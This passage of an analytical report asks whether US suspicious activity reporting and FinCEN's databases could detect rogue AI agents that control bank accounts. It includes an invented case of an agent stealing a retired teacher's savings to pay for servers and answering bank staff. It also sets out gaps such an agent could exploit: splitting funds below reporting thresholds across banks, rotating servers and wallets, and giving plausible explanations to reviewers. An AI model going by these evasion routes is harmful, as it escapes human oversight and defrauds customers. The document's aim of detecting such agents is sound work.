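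The banking regulators also have rules on suspected crimes, which contain the $25,000 figure that some sources quote as if it were the general threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires a national bank to report if it believes it was the victim of a crime, or that someone used it to commit one. The threshold is $5,000 if the bank has a substantial basis for identifying a suspect, and $25,000 if it does not. These duties apply in addition to FinCEN's rule.

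| | Banks, FinCEN's rule | Banks, regulators' rules on suspected crimes | Money services businesses, FinCEN's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest amount | $5,000 | $5,000 with a suspect, $25,000 without, any amount for crimes by insiders | $2,000, or $5,000 if the issuer of a money order or traveler's check finds the transaction in clearance records |
| Is it enough that the transaction is unusual for the customer and unexplained? | Yes | No | No |
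| Deadline after detecting the facts | 30 days, or up to 60 to identify a suspect | 30 days, or up to 60 to identify a suspect | 30 days |

Under all of these rules, the duty to report depends on the money, the purpose of the transaction and the customer's usual conduct. Whether a person or software ordered the payment makes no difference in itself. FinCEN's rule for banks covers hiding the "control" of funds, but only funds from illegal activities, so using a human name to conceal an agent's control of honestly earned money is not a ground for a report.

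### Four accounts

In the first case, a customer lends an agent a login, against the bank's terms, and has it pay the rent and manage savings. The payments will total more than $5,000 within months. The bank still has no duty to report them, because breaking the terms is a matter between the customer and the bank, and the money is legitimate and has an obvious purpose.

Suppose the same agent then buys a large amount of cryptocurrency for someone who has never owned any. This is unusual for the customer and may trigger an alert. A member of staff calls, and the customer explains that an assistant made the purchase as asked. The bank now has a reasonable explanation, so the inquiry ends. The bank is likely to file a report only if the customer denies having authorised the purchase. It would then suspect a break-in or theft, and its grounds for filing would be the same whether a hacker or the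 customer's own assistant was responsible.

Suppose an agent does honest freelance work and spends its earnings on cloud servers. Its income is legal, and buying computing is a normal business expense. If the bank has the account on file as a freelancer's, the activity isn't unusual. The bank would have no duty to report it even if it knew that the account was run by software that nobody was directing any longer. Voluntary filing doesn't clearly solve this, because it also depends on a possible violation of law.

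Such an agent might still give a bank other reasons to file. It might have opened the account under a stolen identity, or the customer on file might be a pensioner with no reason to rent servers. The duty to report also depends on the amount, and begins at $2,000 for a payment firm and $5,000 for a bank. At the $200 a week that the blogging agent earned, an account would receive $2,000 in ten weeks and $5,000 in 25. But a payment firm has fewer grounds for reporting, because it doesn't have to report a payment merely for being out of character.

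An agent that moves the proceeds of scams is the easy case. Money arrives from people who don't know each other and leaves within hours, which suggests that it comes from crime, and the bank needs only a reason to suspect this. If the scheme is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The duty to report is the same whether a criminal runs the agent or nobody does. But the thresholds leave a gap because each institution adds up only the transactions that pass through it. An agent could spread the money over many small accounts at different banks and keep each bank's share below $5,000. Human launderers do this too, but they need time or helpers to manage the accounts.

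The last case is an account with no identifiable person behind it. The name is invented, and nobody at the address has heard of the customer. If the bank suspects the money is illegal, or can find no lawful purpose for the activity, FinCEN's $5,000 threshold applies even without a suspect. The bank may take up to 30 extra days to look for one but must file by the sixtieth day either way.

The lack of a suspect matters more if the bank's only concern is that somebody defrauded the bank itself. The regulators' rules then require a report only if the amount is at least $25,000. In practice the two rules overlap, because the proceeds of a fraud are also money from illegal activity, so a careful bank would probably file at $5,000. The national-bank rule also requires a bank that learns a suspect used an alias to report the suspect's true identity. This requirement was written for criminals with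 false papers, and an agent acting under an invented name may have no true identity to report.

The bank might not discover that no person is running the account, either. When its staff call or write to the customer, an agent might answer. The agents in the Axios story had already contacted call centers, and an agent that can ask a bank for help can also answer its questions. If the agent explains its income plausibly, the reviewer may accept this as a reasonable explanation and close the alert.

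So the test works well for agents that launder money and fairly well for those that use false identities. It would miss a rogue agent that earned money honestly through an account in the name of a real but absent customer. This agent may have done nothing illegal, and Congress didn't create the reporting system to find it. But anyone using SARs to estimate how many agents support themselves should expect the reports to heavily overrepresent criminal agents.

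### Pressure to file

Banks applying the test lean toward filing, because a bank that fails to file can face a large penalty, while one that files unnecessarily loses only staff time. Federal law protects it from being sued over the report. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* reports that FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer. These penalties cover more than missing SARs, but they give compliance officers a reason to be cautious.

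Examiners add to the pressure to file, although the FFIEC manual instructs them not to criticise a bank with a sound process over a single decision not to file, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that many institutions felt pushed to report any cash transaction approaching $10,000, even without a sign that the customer was avoiding the currency transaction report. Banks were then expected to close the accounts of customers with several SARs, and some restaurants and hair salons that handled a lot of cash may have lost their accounts this way.

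Banks' habit of filing SARs when in doubt is wasteful, but it helps bring agent-run accounts into the SAR database. An agent-run account that is merely puzzling is most likely to be reported by a bank that files on whatever it can't quite explain. The reforms of 2025 and 2026 are meant to discourage such filings.

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators answered four common questions about SARs. The answers corrected banks' misunderstandings of the law without changing it. Transactions near $10,000 don't by themselves require a SAR. A bank that has filed a SAR doesn't have to separately review whether the activity continues. If it chooses to file follow-up reports, each can cover a 90-day period and is due 30 days after that period ends. A bank also doesn't have to document a decision not to file a SAR.

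The answer about follow-up reviews could matter more for agents than the one about cash, which hardly affects them. An agent doesn't take breaks, so a series of reports on the same account over a year might show a steady pattern of activity that a single report would not. Banks can still file such a series, and their ordinary monitoring must still be able to catch continuing activity. But Treasury Undersecretary John Hurley, previewing the answers, called the routine reviews "not a good use of resources", and many banks will presumably drop them. With fewer repeat reports, a bank may also be slower to close an agent's account.

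FinCEN now says that a short statement will usually suffice for a bank that chooses to record a decision not to file a SAR. This affects the 96% of alerts that never lead to one. A bank that learned in 2027 how to recognise agents from their payments could check its past alerts much more easily if reviewers had written down what they saw and why they dismissed each alert. Crowell & Moring expect many banks to go on documenting these decisions in case a regulator later challenges them, so perhaps only some of this information will be lost. The account records would still exist without the reviewers' notes, but someone would have to know which accounts to examine.

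The larger reform is a rule on compliance programs that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to replace a 2024 draft. According to FinCEN's summary (2026), the rule would let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas. Once a bank had properly set up its program, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious deficiencies, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. The proposal would reduce the fear of punishment that leads banks to file reports they consider useless, but it wouldn't change the legal test for a SAR.

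How this affects the detection of agents depends on where banks think the risk is. The accounting firm BDO explains that the proposal would require banks to take account of the government's list of national priorities for fighting financial crime. FinCEN (2026) notes that it issued the first list in June 2021, long before banks reported agents in their customers' accounts. A bank could decide for itself that agents are a high risk, and the alarm among the executives who spoke to Axios suggests that some will. But the proposal would also let a bank watch low-risk areas less closely, such as ordinary customers' accounts with modest payments, where a quiet agent would be hardest to notice. On balance, the reform would probably produce fewer reports on accounts that are odd without being obviously criminal.

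The rule was still only a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The comment period had closed on June 9, and the Federal Reserve, which hadn't joined the other banking regulators in April, proposed a matching rule in July. On November 17, FinCEN proposed a further rule on customer due diligence, the information that banks collect to understand their customers. The FDIC (2026), one of the banking regulators, announced that comments would be due 60 days after publication, so a final version is unlikely before 2027. The outcome matters for AI agents because a bank can recognise a transaction as unusual only if it knows what the customer usually does.

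Neither the 2025 answers nor the April proposal changes the dollar thresholds. Members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN in June that they were "deeply disappointed" by the omission. In July, FinCEN's director said Treasury officials might still raise the thresholds, as Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*. A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the $5,000 threshold to $10,000 and the $2,000 threshold to $3,000, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025).

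FinCEN once estimated that a change of this size, a doubling of the SAR thresholds, would have cut the number of SARs that banks filed in 2018 by 21%, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Supporters of the bill think small reports are of little use to law enforcement, and for most crimes they may be right. But the accounts that banks no longer reported would include those of agents that only just cover their costs. At $200 a week, an account would take almost a year to receive $10,000.

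## What the report would say about an AI agent

A bank files a SAR on an electronic form that has numbered items for facts such as names and amounts, followed by a free-text narrative. The current instructions, which FinCEN (2026) released in April, contain no item for recording that software operated an account. An agent will therefore appear in a SAR only if the filer describes it in words.

### The subject

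The first part of the form identifies the bank's suspects, called subjects. A subject is either an individual, with a first name and a date of birth, or an entity, with the legal name on its founding documents. An AI agent is neither. If the bank can't identify any subject, the filer ticks a box for missing information, leaves the personal details blank and describes the unknown subject in the narrative.

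How misleading the report is depends on whose account the agent used. If it broke into a customer's account, the customer is a victim, and FinCEN tells filers not to list victims as subjects. The filer would tick the box for missing information, as for any thief the bank couldn't identify. The report would then give no sign that an AI agent was involved, though it would avoid listing the wrong person as the subject.

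Money mules are a harder case. A mule is a known subject, so the mule's name goes on the form. FinCEN wants no separate entry for unknown subjects when there is a known one, so an agent that hired the mule could appear only in the narrative. If the filer doesn't mention there that someone else was giving the orders, the mule will seem to have acted alone.

An agent whose developer has lost interest in it would be even harder to recognise. The filer must explain a subject's relationship to an account in the narrative, unless the subject owns the account. Because the developer owns the account, the filer doesn't have to explain who controls it, even though an investigator would most need to know that.

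### Boxes and technical data

The next part lists 77 specific types of suspicious activity in ten categories, and the filer must tick at least one box. Account takeover, suspicious use of third parties, and a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose are among several types that could describe an agent's conduct, but they describe human conduct equally well.

Each category also has an "Other" box with a text field, where a filer could write "AI agent". FinCEN bans certain stock phrases, including "unknown" and "computer generated", from text fields outside the narrative, presumably because filers used them as padding.

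Filers can still report an agent without a dedicated box. The form's lists of products and payment methods have no box for cryptocurrency either, so filers report it under "Other" and in the narrative. But agents are harder to report, because bank staff know when a payment is in cryptocurrency but often can't tell when an agent is making it.

The items for technical data are probably the most useful for finding agents. Filers can enter up to 99 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, with the date and time the subject used each one to contact the bank. They can also list indicators of a cyber event, such as malware or suspicious email addresses, and define their own type of indicator under "Other". If a program identified itself by name when it logged in, the filer could enter that name under "Other".

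An IP address belonging to a data centre suggests that a server logged in rather than a phone. This is weak evidence of an agent, because people who use a virtual private network, a service that relays their traffic, also appear to connect from data centres. However, IP addresses can link reports even when nobody has recognised an agent. If one agent ran accounts at four banks from the same server, the same address could appear in four reports, each with a different name.

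This works only if filers enter the addresses. FinCEN expects banks to report such information when they have it, but these items are optional. In one of its examples of acceptable reporting, a bank's IT staff are too busy restoring services to investigate a break-in, so the filer enters only the name of the targeted system. For a small theft, compliance staff may not bother to request login records from another department.

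The form can change. FinCEN added these technical items after many filers had described cyber events in their narratives, where the details were harder to retrieve.

### The narrative

FinCEN calls the narrative critical and gives filers a checklist for it. Filers should explain what made the activity suspicious, whether the transactions were completed or only attempted, who benefited and how, and what explanation the subject or any witness gave. The checklist doesn't include whether a person or software carried out the activity. Filers may add anything they think would help investigators, so a bank that recognises an agent can describe it, but nothing prompts a bank to consider whether an agent was involved.

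A careful filer might come to suspect the agent by asking who benefited. If an agent spent stolen money on its own servers, the only visible beneficiary would be a hosting company that sold its services at the normal price. A filer who can't name anyone who gained from a theft has a reason to reconsider who committed it.

The filer can attach one data table of up to one megabyte, such as a list of transactions. The bank keeps all other supporting documents for five years and must give them to the authorities on request. So even a report with few details in its narrative can lead an investigator to detailed login records, if someone picks out the report within those five years.

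### Key terms

The form's second item is a 50-character field for a note to FinCEN. Filers use it only when a report responds to a FinCEN advisory or some other targeted activity. The note usually contains a key term, a code that lets analysts find all the reports on one subject.

For example, FinCEN (2026) issued an alert in July 2026 about fraud rings that enrol fake students in colleges to collect federal aid. It asked institutions that saw signs of this to write "FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD" in both the note and the narrative, tick the "Other" box under fraud, and write "Federal Student Aid Fraud" beside it. An analyst can then find the reports without guessing how each bank worded its suspicion.

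FinCEN's list of key terms, as updated in July 2026, has no term for AI agents. The list has more than 80 entries going back to 2009, and it covers subjects as specific as fuel smuggling by Mexican cartels, timeshare fraud and human trafficking during the 2026 World Cup.

The nearest term is FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD, from the November 2024 warning about deepfakes (faked images, audio or video). It marks how someone deceived the institution. It could pick up an agent that opened an account with a faked photograph, but it would also pick up the many human fraudsters who did the same, and it wouldn't apply to an agent that used a customer's real login. The older terms for account takeover and ransomware have the same weakness, because they mark the type of crime and not who or what committed it.

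The student aid alert comes closer to describing an agent. A fake student usually has to stay enrolled for 60% of the term before the fraudsters can keep the full refund, and FinCEN says they may use AI chatbots to do the coursework. According to the FBI, other rings pay people to do it. Reports carry the same key term whether chatbots or people did the coursework, so counting them wouldn't show how many involved software.

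FinCEN has continued to issue alerts since July. On September 3, FinCEN (2026) published one on overseas scam centres that lure victims into fake crypto investments. On October 1 it issued an alert on the A7 network, a Russia-linked payment network, according to Newsroom America. Two weeks later it issued another on the diversion of religious tithes, which the same outlet covered in *FinCEN Alerts Banks to Iranian Regime Abuse of Religious Charity Networks* (2026). At the end of October it issued a notice on the misuse of charities and an "Alert on Risks Associated with Foreign-Agent-Directed Transactions". Both titles appear in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026).

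The agents in the title of that last alert are human intermediaries, not AI agents. IANS's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers* (2026) explains that an overseas commercial agent tells a US money-transfer company to pay another foreign business, which the agent may describe as a supplier or partner. FinCEN is concerned that the bank handling the payment may know little about the agent, the recipient or the deal behind it. The reports that FinCEN linked to such payments total more than $8 billion for 2021 to 2025, but this figure does not measure AI activity.

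The alert will also make searches for AI agents slightly harder. FinCEN asked filers to mark these reports "FIN2026FOREIGNAGENT", according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026). The SAR form already uses "agent" for a business that handles transactions on a financial institution's behalf, such as a supermarket that sells money orders.

### One account, two narratives

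The effect of the filer's wording is easiest to see in an invented example. An AI agent has obtained a retired teacher's banking password and spends the teacher's savings on its own running costs. The bank notices and files a SAR. One filer might write:

> Between September 1 and September 21, 2026, an unknown suspect gained access to the customer's online account and made 46 unauthorized transfers totaling $9,400 to a crypto exchange and an internet services company. The logins came from an IP address the customer had not used before. The customer, a retired teacher, denies making the transfers. The bank has blocked online access and is reporting the activity as account takeover fraud.

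Another filer, with the same evidence, might write:

> Between September 1 and September 21, 2026, an AI agent appears to have operated the customer's online account without authorization. It made 46 transfers totaling $9,400 to a crypto exchange and a company that rents out servers for AI models. It logged in every 30 minutes, day and night, from an IP address at a commercial data center. When the bank delayed a transfer, the agent answered each of the bank's questions in the support chat within three seconds, and one answer included the text "keep server credit above $200." The customer, a retired teacher, denies making the transfers or using any AI tool. The bank does not know who, if anyone, controls the agent. The bank is reporting this activity as account takeover fraud.

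Both narratives are accurate, and the same boxes would be checked on both forms: missing subject information, account takeover, and a cyber event against a customer. Anyone reading the first report would imagine a human thief. Only the second is a sighting, meaning it has enough detail for a reader to recognise that an AI agent ran the account.

The table shows which searches would find each report, assuming that the searcher can look through both the numbered items and the text.

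| Search | "Unknown suspect" report | "AI agent" report |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's account number | Found | Found |
| The box for account takeover, or its key term | Found, among all other takeovers | Found, among all other takeovers |
| The data centre's IP address | Found, if the filer entered it | Found, if the filer entered it |
| FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD | Missed | Missed |
| "AI agent" | Missed | Found |
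| "Agent" | Missed | Found, among reports on human agents |
| "Bot" | Missed | Missed |

The last row matters because banks have no agreed term for this activity. Filers may write "bot", "automated script" or "non-human activity". Without a key term, an analyst would have to guess all of these, and would also retrieve many reports on the simple programs that criminals have long used to test stolen passwords.

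The details in the narrative help distinguish an AI agent from such programs. The login pattern is weak evidence, because a simple program can also log in every 30 minutes from a data centre. The support chat is much better evidence of a language model, because a simple program couldn't normally answer questions that nobody had prepared it for. The stray instruction about server credit suggests that the model was managing a budget. A criminal could have given it that instruction the same morning, so these details don't establish that the agent was rogue, and the filer was right to leave open whether anyone controlled it.

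Most filers would probably write something closer to the first version. Account takeover is enough to justify the report, everyone at the bank understands it, and a compliance officer who mentions an AI agent has to be ready to defend the claim.

### Reports drafted with AI

Software may increasingly write the first draft of the narrative. Two papers from 2025 describe systems that do this, and their designs give some idea of whether the draft would include a detail like the stray instruction.

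Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first gave raw case data to general-purpose language models. The models handled simple cases, but when a case had several subjects, overlapping crimes and a long transaction history, they became unreliable and invented events, even when instructed not to add anything. The researchers then divided the work among specialised AI agents. One classifies the likely type of crime, others look for particular warning signs, such as a login from an unusual place, and another writes the draft. A checking agent compares the draft with the warning signs before a human investigator edits it.

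Six investigators at one financial technology company rated the drafts, giving them an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for saving time. The paper converts these averages into percentages and reports 70% completeness and time savings of 61%. Even the lowest possible mark would convert to 20%, so the 61% doesn't mean that the work took 61% less time.

Naik and colleagues didn't test whether unusual details reach the final draft, but several features of the design would tend to remove them. The tool that extracts warning signs deliberately leaves out low-level details and reports broad categories, so a login every 30 minutes from a data centre could reach the drafting agent only as "anomalous access". The classifier then looks for known types of crime. The checking agent flags any warning sign the draft omits, but it can't flag one that no part of the system was built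 to look for. It also checks new drafts for consistency with previously approved narratives, and hardly any of those will have mentioned an AI agent.

Some parts of the design could also help. One checks customers' messages for anomalies, and the investigators rated it 4 out of 5, so it might well pick out the strange sentence in the support chat. Another looks for compromised accounts and scored 4.67. Human filers also copy old reports and reach for familiar categories, particularly when they are tired, so the human narratives used for comparison have flaws too.

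*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype built with a Danish start-up and tried on about 816,000 sales of game-related NFTs, which are unique digital items recorded on a blockchain. The prototype assembles a case and drafts the report in under a minute, compared with an industry average of about two hours. Compliance staff reviewed drafts against the Danish FIU's model of a good report and found them useful. This early evaluation didn't test the prototype in daily use or measure how accurate the narratives were.

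The paper prints one of the drafts, about a new crypto wallet that traded NFTs back and forth with the same seller for 30 days, always at around $60 to $65. The draft suggests market manipulation or wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. It doesn't mention that a program might have made the trades, although such regular trading would fit one. Wash trading may well be the right explanation, and a person could have made the trades. But the draft includes the amounts, the period and both wallet addresses, so a later reader who suspected software could check.

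Both teams used models that are now well out of date, and current ones should make up fewer details and miss fewer relevant ones. The design of the system may matter more than the model. As with automated reviews of alerts, much would depend on the bank's instructions, which could require every draft to state whether software appears to have operated the account and to give the evidence. A model required to address this in every draft could sometimes report an AI agent that wasn't there, so an analyst would need to check any such finding against the login records the bank had kept.

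## Who can search the reports and see a pattern

Even a SAR that clearly describes an AI agent can't show whether the same agent ran accounts at other banks. To find that out, someone has to compare the report with other accounts or reports. A bank can compare only its own customers, and groups of banks that share information see somewhat more. FinCEN can search everything American institutions have filed, and hundreds of government agencies can use its database.

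### Banks alone and together

A bank has more detail about its own accounts than anyone who later reads its reports. It has login and payment records for every customer, including customers whose alerts its staff dismissed. If an agent opened 30 accounts at one bank under 30 names and used them all from the same server, the bank could find them all without outside help, but if the agent opened one account at each of 30 banks, each bank would see only one odd customer.

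Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act partly closes this gap. It lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. Participation is voluntary, and the law protects those who share from civil liability. In *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, Qasim explains that banks use the program to pool signs of deepfakes and of automated takeovers of many accounts at once, and then update their detection models. Qasim, who examines banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas but writes in a personal capacity, doesn't say how many banks do this. Smaller banks have complained that larger ones are slow to answer urgent requests. Banks would need much the same kind of cooperation to find one agent operating at several of them.

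According to FinCEN, over 7,200 institutions were registered to share information under section 314(b) in fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned the section in a SAR narrative. They did so in around 65,480 SARs, or 1.4% of the year's total. The amount of sharing must be higher, because some exchanges don't lead to a SAR and some filers don't mention the sharing. Still, most SARs probably describe what one institution saw by itself.

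A bank also needs a reason to contact another bank, usually that money moved between them. Sharing information on this basis would work well for finding an agent that passed stolen funds through a chain of accounts. But the banks would not connect 30 accounts that never paid each other unless they also compared technical data such as IP addresses. An agent that earned its money honestly would be even harder to find this way, because banks may share information only to look for money laundering or terrorism.

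### What investigators can ask banks

Under section 314(a) of the same statute, a law enforcement agency can ask thousands of institutions at once, through FinCEN, to look for accounts and transactions of people it reasonably suspects of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 subjects. The requests involved 13,887 institutions and produced 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per subject.

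This is the closest thing the United States has to a search of all its banks' customer records, and it covers accounts on which no bank has ever filed a SAR. But investigators need a suspect to start from. If they knew 20 identities that an agent had used, they could find its other accounts under those identities, though not an account under a twenty-first.

FinCEN Exchange, a voluntary partnership of government agencies, financial institutions and other companies, meets to discuss types of crime and doesn't need a suspect to do so. Officials could describe how agent-run accounts tend to behave, and banks could then check their own records. FinCEN's topics for fiscal 2025 include cartels, fentanyl, Iran, human trafficking, and the use of technology against fraud and scams, but not AI agents. The topics follow the government's priorities. For example, one new series of meetings supported an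 executive order that designated cartels as terrorist organizations. FinCEN would probably hold a meeting on AI agents only after senior officials had decided that the agents mattered.

### The national database

In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could use BSA Search, FinCEN's online tool for searching SARs and other BSA reports. Most appear to be in law enforcement, since GAO counted 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to currency transaction reports. The rest include regulators and national security agencies. Users made over 2.52 million searches that year.

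That was about 4% of all searches. Certain federal agencies made the other 61.38 million through what FinCEN calls integrated access. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026), FinCEN gives an agency a copy of the entire dataset, and the agency loads it into its own systems. The agency must first show why the search tool can't meet its needs. As of 2019, 11 agencies had copies, and about 35,000 people could use them, compared with about 14,000 outside users of the search tool. FinCEN reserved the copies for agencies with especially sensitive missions, such as fighting terrorism and drug trafficking or securing the border.

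IRS criminal investigators made over 3.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. That is more than the total for all users of the online tool, so at least 1.4 million of the IRS searches must have gone through integrated access.

An agency with its own full copy of the reports can search them faster, write its own software and combine the reports with its other records. It could, for instance, group all reports that share an IP address, regardless of whom they name. BSA Search lets users filter results and upload lists of names, identification numbers and addresses to check, which suits an investigator who already has a list of suspects. Apart from FinCEN, the agencies with copies are therefore in the best position to find an AI agent that nobody has yet identified.

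The same audit criticised FinCEN for failing to document why it began offering these copies, record its reviews of agencies' requests, or check later whether agencies still needed them. FinCEN accepted the criticism and now requires a reassessment every five years.

### Looking up a suspect and searching for a pattern

In most searches of the database, the investigator probably already has a suspect and wants to know what banks have reported. According to the audit, users retrieve the data by personal identifier, such as a name, and IRS figures are consistent with this. In 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had at least one associated BSA filing, but only the 11.7% mentioned earlier began with one.

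Even the 11.7% probably overstates how often investigators discover a pattern, because many of these cases will have begun like the chiropractor's, with someone reading a single report that named a suspect. The percentage covers only the IRS. FinCEN gives figures for the FBI too. For example, 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organized crime and drug program are linked to SARs or currency transaction reports, but a link doesn't show whether the report or the investigation came first.

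In a survey of about 1,400 BSA Search users, 86% reported that the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination, but a user could truthfully give this answer after one such case in a whole career. FinCEN itself warns that low response rates may make the results less useful. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the reporting system, argues that FinCEN is breaking the law by not publishing all the data needed to evaluate it.

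An unknown pattern would be easiest to find by starting from a confirmed case. If the FBI established that a rogue agent had run one account, investigators would have the agent's IP addresses, the crypto wallets it paid and perhaps some of its messages to the bank. An analyst could look for other SARs containing the same addresses or wallets, note any new addresses or wallets in those reports, and search again. After a few rounds, the analyst might have found a dozen accounts at different banks, each under a different name. The method fails if filers left the technical items blank, or if the agent used a new server and a new wallet for every account.

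Without a confirmed case, the analyst would have to search for features that agents are likely to share, such as logins at all hours from data centres and regular payments for computing. But agent-run accounts are probably rare in the database. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of the 4.8 million SARs filed in a year are about them. A program that recognised 90% of those reports and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 450 correctly and about 48,000 wrongly, so fewer than one in 100 flagged reports would be about an agent-run account.

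Reading all of the flagged reports at five minutes each would take about 4,000 hours, or a year's work for two people. An agency that wanted an answer could assign the staff, but the reading wouldn't get done in the course of ordinary investigations. Most of the 450 accounts would probably belong to customers with AI assistants or to criminals using agents as tools, and the analysts would need the banks' own records to tell whether a person was still in charge.

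FinCEN has carried out at least one roughly similar broad search. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* describes using "cutting edge technology" to target more than 100 money services businesses near the border with Mexico. The operation led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the IRS for examination and over 50 letters about compliance. FinCEN seems to have started from a region and a type of business, not from a tip about one company. This was easier than finding agents, though, because FinCEN knew what kind of business it was looking for.

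### FinCEN's staff and its own AI tools

FinCEN had the equivalent of 259 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, or one for about every 18,500 new SARs. Many of them write rules, enforce them or run computer systems, so its staff can't read most SARs. AML Intelligence (2026), citing the New York Times, put FinCEN's headcount at 244 in November 2025, down from 275 a year earlier. FinCEN's analysts produced about 540 analytical reports for law enforcement and other government users in fiscal 2025.

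FinCEN has asked Congress for enough money to employ 314 people in fiscal 2027. The request includes $6 million and four positions for AI and advanced data analysis. Another $1 million would pay for four analysts in a new group to study BSA data on child smuggling, trafficking and sexual abuse. A group of the same size dedicated to AI agents would presumably also cost about $1 million, roughly half a percent of FinCEN's requested appropriation, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

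FinCEN also planned to release two AI tools in 2026. The first, FinChat, was due between April and June and would answer its staff's questions using BSA data. The second, due between July and September, would give outside users semantic search of SAR narratives, which finds text by meaning rather than exact words. FinCEN does not appear to have announced the launch of either tool.

An analyst using semantic search could describe an account that software seemed to be operating and find matching narratives, even if the filers used different words. In the invented case of the retired teacher, the search would find the narrative that describes an AI agent but would probably miss the one that mentions only an unknown suspect.

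The FBI has started counting AI cases in the cybercrime complaints it receives from the public, which are separate from suspicious activity reports. Its report on 2025 was the first to include a category for AI, and Qasim gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Qasim considers this an underestimate because it includes only cases where victims recognised that AI was involved. The category covers scams that use AI in any way, so the totals don't show how many involved an agent. But they do show that an agency can start counting cases before it can reliably detect them.

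### Across borders

No international body holds all countries' reports. An agent might use an American bank, a British payment firm and an exchange in Singapore, and each country's FIU would have at most the reports from institutions in that country. The units exchange information case by case through the Egmont Group. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,115 responses to requests from foreign units.

A request, like a database lookup, works best when the unit making it already has a name, an account or a payment to ask about. Units can also send each other information unprompted, which is called a spontaneous disclosure. FinCEN received 888 of these in fiscal 2025 and sent 359. Spontaneous disclosures are more promising for sharing an unfamiliar pattern, because the receiving unit may not know there is anything to ask about. However, the sending unit must first recognise the pattern and realise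 that it concerns the other country.

FinCEN and its foreign counterparts can exchange information quickly when the facts are clear. Through its Rapid Response Program, FinCEN works with them to recover money stolen in online fraud. Victims reported over $362.6 million to the program in fiscal 2025, and foreign partners froze half of it, including about $21 million from account takeovers. They could also freeze money that an AI agent stole from an American customer and sent abroad, even if everyone involved believed the thief was human.

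Some countries have partnerships in which officials and banks work together more closely than in the American programs. In Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which began in 2015, investigators and bank staff discuss live cases, and the banks then look for relevant accounts. The taskforce reaches far fewer institutions than a section 314(a) request, but its participants can discuss theories as well as names. A bank employee could suggest that several customers in a case were one piece of software, and staff at other banks could check.

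Singapore went further with COSMIC, a platform that its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched in 2024 with six large banks. A bank can use it to share information about a customer whose behaviour shows enough of certain warning signs. Because the regulator runs the platform, it can analyse what the banks share. Under section 314(b), by contrast, American banks deal with each other directly, and FinCEN may learn nothing unless one of them files a SAR. COSMIC is better designed to reveal patterns across banks, but at launch it covered only those six banks and three subjects: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. An agent's activity might therefore appear on COSMIC if it used shell companies, but probably not if it used a pensioner's account.

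In fiscal 2025, FinCEN and Canada's financial intelligence unit hosted an event for officials from the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. In its account of the event, FinCEN mentions Chinese money laundering, fentanyl, human trafficking and online child sexual exploitation. These are well-known crimes with identifiable victims or suspects, and AI agents do not yet have a comparable place on the agenda.

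### Whether a government AI institute could get access

The people who know most about how AI agents behave don't work at FIUs. In the US government, many of them work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Neither body is publicly known to have access to suspicious activity reports or an agreement with an FIU to study them.

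To get access in the United States, an agency sends FinCEN a written request. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, FinCEN staff then decide whether the agency's need is sufficient and consistent with the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act. If they approve, FinCEN and the agency sign a memorandum of understanding, and a coordinator at the agency authorises individual users.

The audit describes the purposes as combating money laundering, including through criminal, tax and regulatory investigations and risk assessments, tracing criminal money, and intelligence work to protect against terrorism. FinCEN gives access to certain law enforcement, intelligence and regulatory agencies. CAISI doesn't investigate crimes or regulate banks, so it isn't an obvious candidate for access. Its best argument would be that it needed the reports for a risk assessment. A study of how criminals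 launder money with AI agents would fit the purposes fairly well, but a search for agents that had escaped human control, whatever they did with their money, would fit badly because losing control of software isn't a financial crime.

Privacy law also requires FinCEN to publish a notice explaining how it uses and shares the records. FinCEN may disclose them for a "routine use" that is listed in the notice and compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The notice dates from 2014, but FinCEN is revising it and could add a use that covers research on AI. FinCEN used to let staff from other agencies come to its office and search the data on its computers, which would have suited an occasional user such as CAISI. It ended this program in response to the auditors' finding that it had let 11 agencies take part without signing the required agreements.

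A simpler arrangement would be for CAISI to explain to FinCEN's analysts how agents log in, write and spend money, and for the analysts to run the searches. CAISI would then need no access to personal data, and FinCEN could share the results in whatever form the confidentiality rules allow. An agency that already has a full copy of the database and whose mission covers the case could also ask CAISI for technical advice. Both options depend on someone at FinCEN or a partner agency first taking an interest in the subject.

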